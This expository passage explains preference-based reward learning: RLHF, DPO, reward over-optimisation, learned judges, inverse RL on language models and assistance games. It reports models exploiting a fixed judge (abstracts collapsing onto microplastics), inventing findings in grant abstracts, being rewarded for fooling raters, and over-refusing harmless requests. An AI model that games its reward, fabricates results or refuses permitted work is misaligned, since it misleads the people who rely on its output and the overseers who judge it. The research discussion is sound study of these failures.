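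However, she may consider that a day off leaves her rested tomorrow. She then compares the Q-values, 59.86 for working tired and 62.07 for the day off, and chooses the day off 90 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks she is judging each day by itself would infer that tired work is worth −2.2. Learning from comparisons therefore requires a model of how people answer, just as learning from demonstrations requires a model of how people act.

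### From backflips to language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method could train deep RL agents. An agent acted in a simulated environment, and people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict their choices from the sum of the rewards in each clip, while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. The agent's training, the collection of comparisons and the network's training all ran at the same time. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

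With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched RL with the true reward on simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. On Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Nobody could have demonstrated a backflip with that body, and it is unclear how to write a reward function for one, but people could easily recognise a good attempt.

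Developers later applied the method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the process usually has three stages:

1. Train the model on good examples of the task, which gives a reference model, π_ref.
2. Sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x.
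3. Use RL to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the new model's answers.

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and the penalty discourages answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

This was still the usual way to train general assistants in 2025, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). Where no program can check the answers, developers can also have another language model score them against a written list of criteria. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such lists are hard to design and that a model trained against a fixed judge may learn to exploit it.

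### How close this is to IRL

Fitting a reward model is IRL in a broad sense, because it infers a reward from human choices. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes RLHF and IRL as two ways to learn desired behaviour from people, with RLHF using preferences and IRL using demonstrations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the two similar "in spirit".

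But when the worker takes a day off, she gives up pay and lives with the result, whereas a rater who prefers one answer to another usually gives up nothing and may never need the answer. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, so the contractors' choices reflected their understanding of the instructions at least as much as their values.

A rater who judges a complete answer doesn't have to plan, so the observer doesn't need to know the rater's discount factor or beliefs about transitions. Standard IRL depends on getting both right. Comparisons can also cover situations that a demonstrator would avoid, such as the worker's exhausted state. They are better suited to questions about the quality of an answer than to questions about how someone wants to live.

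### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the third stage of RLHF. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

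r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two of them. The probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is therefore 1/(1 + e^−g), where

g = β ln[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β ln[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)].

DPO adjusts the language model itself until this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. The reward is implicit, meaning that no network outputs it but it can be calculated from the two models' probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the preferred answer's probability and halved the other's. The difference in reward is then 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, so the formula predicts that 53 per cent of people would choose the preferred answer. For the formula to predict 73 per cent, training would have to multiply the preferred answer's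 probability relative to the other's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The comparisons determine the reward only up to an arbitrary amount added to every answer to the same prompt. This is the same ambiguity as reward shaping in a one-step episode, and it is harmless because it never changes which answer to a prompt is best. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at summarising text and answering in single-turn dialogue. But DPO relies on the same assumptions about raters, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the errors that arise when people's comparisons misrepresent their preferences.

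### Over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the inferred reward lowers the true one. This can happen even if the reward model is nearly always right. Suppose a language model can give 1,000 answers to a question, all equally likely at first. The reward model gives about 1 to each of the 999 sensible answers but mistakenly gives 10 to the one nonsense answer. This mistake makes it misrank fewer than 1 per cent of random pairs, but a language model that simply maximises the reward will always give the nonsense answer.

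The KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With β = 1, the formula for the best policy gives the nonsense a probability of 89 per cent. With β = 5, the probability falls to 0.6 per cent, but the model also learns less from real differences in quality. Being better by 1 then multiplies an answer's odds against the alternative by only 1.2, instead of 2.7.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They fitted a second reward model to its judgements and trained language models against that one. As training went on, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For RL, they found that the gain follows

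R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. If this formula holds far enough, the whole gain is gone by the time d is e, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak. A KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold reward reached at a given distance, so its effect was much like that of stopping earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward.

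Bou and colleagues, for example, trained a language model to write abstracts of research papers and used a version of Claude with fixed weights as the judge. The judge was shown each generated abstract next to a real one, was told that the real ones were biomedical, and had to pick the real one. The trained model received a reward whenever the judge picked its abstract instead. Its reward rose steadily, but its abstracts became less varied and it never learned to keep to biomedical topics. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

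This is direct evidence against premise 4 as it stands. A reward can be accurate for the behaviour it was fitted to and still teach a system to behave badly. One remedy is to keep collecting judgements as the system changes. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. Bou and colleagues had similar success when they replaced the fixed judge with one that trained alongside the writer. Nearly all the abstracts were then biomedical, and they were about as varied at the end of training as at the start.

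### Learning rewards from expert answers

The judge that trains alongside the writer is an adversarial IRL method of the kind that began with GAIL. It learns to tell reference answers from generated ones, and the probability it gives to "reference" is the writer's only reward. Bou and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with known correct answers, but used the checker only to measure the results:

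| Task | RL with a checker | Supervised training on the answers | Learned reward, best judge shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 0.5% | 94.9% |
| Writing code that combines numbers to reach a target | 85.8% | 44.9% | 87.8% |
| Working out a molecule's formula from its structure | 67.9% | 94.5% | 81.6% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between the learned reward and the checker are within the margin of error, and the learned reward had more training steps. Supervised training was clearly the best method on the third task. Still, the first row is impressive, because the judge was given only questions and answers, and a system can't imitate correct products without getting the digits right. Larger judges generally produced better rewards.

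*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses expert demonstrations to train one language model both to write answers and to pick out the expert's answer from a pair. When judging a pair, the model can also declare a tie, which keeps the reward informative when the two answers are equally good. The method beat the best alternative that works without an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 points on harder mathematics. It also raised by 19.1 points the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to an expert's.

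In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward for the reasoning as well as the answer. Their method outperformed supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and data set. For one model, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 70.1 to 85.8 per cent when the method gave one score at the end of each solution, but fell to 38.4 per cent when it scored every token separately. The method counts a generated solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, which for mathematics is close to having an answer checker.

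Tasks without a correct answer are a harder test of whether such a reward serves anyone. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. People with a biomedical PhD, or studying for one, saw each abstract next to the real one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55 per cent of the time. For three leading commercial models the figure was between 21 and 37 per cent. But the trained model's abstracts included preliminary findings, which it must have invented, since it had no results to draw on. The reward had captured what a convincing proposal looks like, but an applicant or a funding agency would also want the findings to be true.

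### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

Researchers also apply IRL to language models to find out what their training has rewarded. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models to avoid toxic language and then inferred a reward from their outputs. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or harmless with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the reward model used in training. This accuracy is less impressive than it seems because the method learned from pairs already chosen to differ in toxicity, each with a harmless output from the trained model and a toxic one from the original.

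Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid this by comparing a model's answers before and after RLHF. Their network sees one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. In theory, that score is the reward in the DPO formula, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. The researchers tested the method with five known reward models:

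- The correlation between the rankings of answers by the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.
- The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs.
- When the researchers trained a new model on the inferred reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the first trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that they were equally good.

They then split the inferred reward into features and penalised those linked to known faults. In one test, this cut the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. They needed a small set of examples of each fault, perhaps 100 to 500, to find the features, so the method may miss faults that nobody has noticed.

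These results are much better than the theory of IRL would predict for people. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, but they had two advantages that no observer of a person has. They knew that training had maximised a reward with a KL penalty, and they had a copy of the model from before training. An observer of the worker has no earlier version of her, without values, for comparison.

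When the true reward is unknown, a single estimate can look more certain than it is. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) therefore uses Bayesian IRL to show an auditor the range of rewards that fit a model's outputs.

### Assistance games

All the methods so far end with one reward function for a system to maximise. An assistance game drops that step. It has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Alan Fern and colleagues described such problems in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In Laidlaw and colleagues' notation, the reward is

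R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's, and θ stands for whatever the person wants. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it as the person acts. RLHF can be seen as a special case, as Christiano and colleagues noted, in which the only thing the person can do is state preferences.

The assistant has a reason to ask questions because it is uncertain. Suppose it plans one day for the worker when she is tired, and she makes her own choices after that. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that working while tired is worth 4 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth 8. If it is worth 8, she does best to work every day.

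| Worth of tired work | Probability | Loss if she rests | Loss if she works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 0 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 30% | 4.73 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 1.42 | 1.55 |

Without more information, the assistant should tell her to rest, at an expected loss of 1.42. If she can answer a question truthfully, asking is worthwhile as long as the loss from interrupting her is less than 1.42. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure of the lower value expects to lose only 0.24 by telling her to rest, so it should ask only if the loss from interrupting her is less than 0.24.

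The same numbers determine when the assistant should defer to her. Suppose she overrules the assistant but picks the worse option in a fraction e of cases. Letting her decide has an expected loss of 2.96e, so the first assistant should defer if she is wrong less than 48 per cent of the time, and the more confident one only if she is wrong less than about 10 per cent of the time. An assistant that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

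This improves premise 4, since the system no longer has to treat its best guess as the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF can reward a system for fooling its raters, whereas in an assistance game fooling the person is rewarded only if it also gives her what she wants. That holds only if the system correctly treats her reactions as evidence about the reward.

### A wrong prior and the cost of computation

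The assistant's prior, meaning its starting probabilities, can be wrong. If it assigns zero probability to tired work being worth 8, it will never ask, and Bayes' rule will keep that probability at zero whatever she does. A broader prior reduces this danger but makes the problem harder to solve. The assistant also needs a model of how people behave, so all the difficulties of premise 3 apply here too.

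Even with a correct prior and a correct model, finding the best policy is generally infeasible, because the assistant has to plan with part of the state hidden. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a simple version in which the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant then responds. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. The researchers give efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, guarantee an average reward of at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair would achieve. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The assistant in this version also sees the reward after each round, which a real assistant often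 would not.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of much easier games, in which one action by the person is enough to reveal her goal. Suppose she is building one of two towers that share most of their blocks. If she knows that a robot is trying to help, she can start with a block that only her tower needs, even though any order would work. A robot that expects her to choose helpfully can then infer which tower she wants, while one that assumes she is only building may not.

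Laidlaw and colleagues made the largest attempt so far to scale up the method, using the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. An assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero's network to predict the goal and the person's next action, and uses both predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179.

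The assistant also helped real players, who rated it 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. The choice of human model mattered a great deal. A model close to Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions very poorly. The researchers chose one that combined imitation of 18 recorded sessions with some planning.

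The experiment answers the objection about computation better than the one about the prior. The researchers trained the assistant on some houses from a data set and tested it on others, but nobody has a comparable data set of human values. For language models, the researchers suggest using written descriptions of tasks as the hidden goals, a second model to play the user, and a third to judge whether the task was completed. The assistant would then benefit from asking questions over a long conversation. However, the third model would be another learned judge, and the assistant might learn to exploit its errors.

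### Whose values the system learns

A standard reward model combines everyone's comparisons into one function. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always prefer short answers and 40 per cent always prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry formula gives short answers a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If both kinds are equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the trained model gives a short answer 98 per cent of the time. The totals would be the same if every rater slightly preferred short answers, so a developer who sees only the totals can't tell that 40 per cent of people are getting the answer they like less.

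Learning a separate reward for each person, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did for simulated agents, would avoid this. They also describe a proposal by Liscio and colleagues that has three steps: finding out which values matter in a situation, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings. Separate rewards are enough when the system is writing an answer for one reader, but it must combine the rankings when one decision affects several people.

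Observing people's behaviour isn't enough to determine how to combine their rewards. Suppose an assistant controls the heating in a shared office, and infers that a warmer room is worth 3 to one worker and −2 to another. The total is 1, which favours turning up the heat. But if the second worker's choices are twice as random as the assistant assumed, her rewards are twice as large, and the total becomes −1. Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide whether a person with stronger preferences should count for more.
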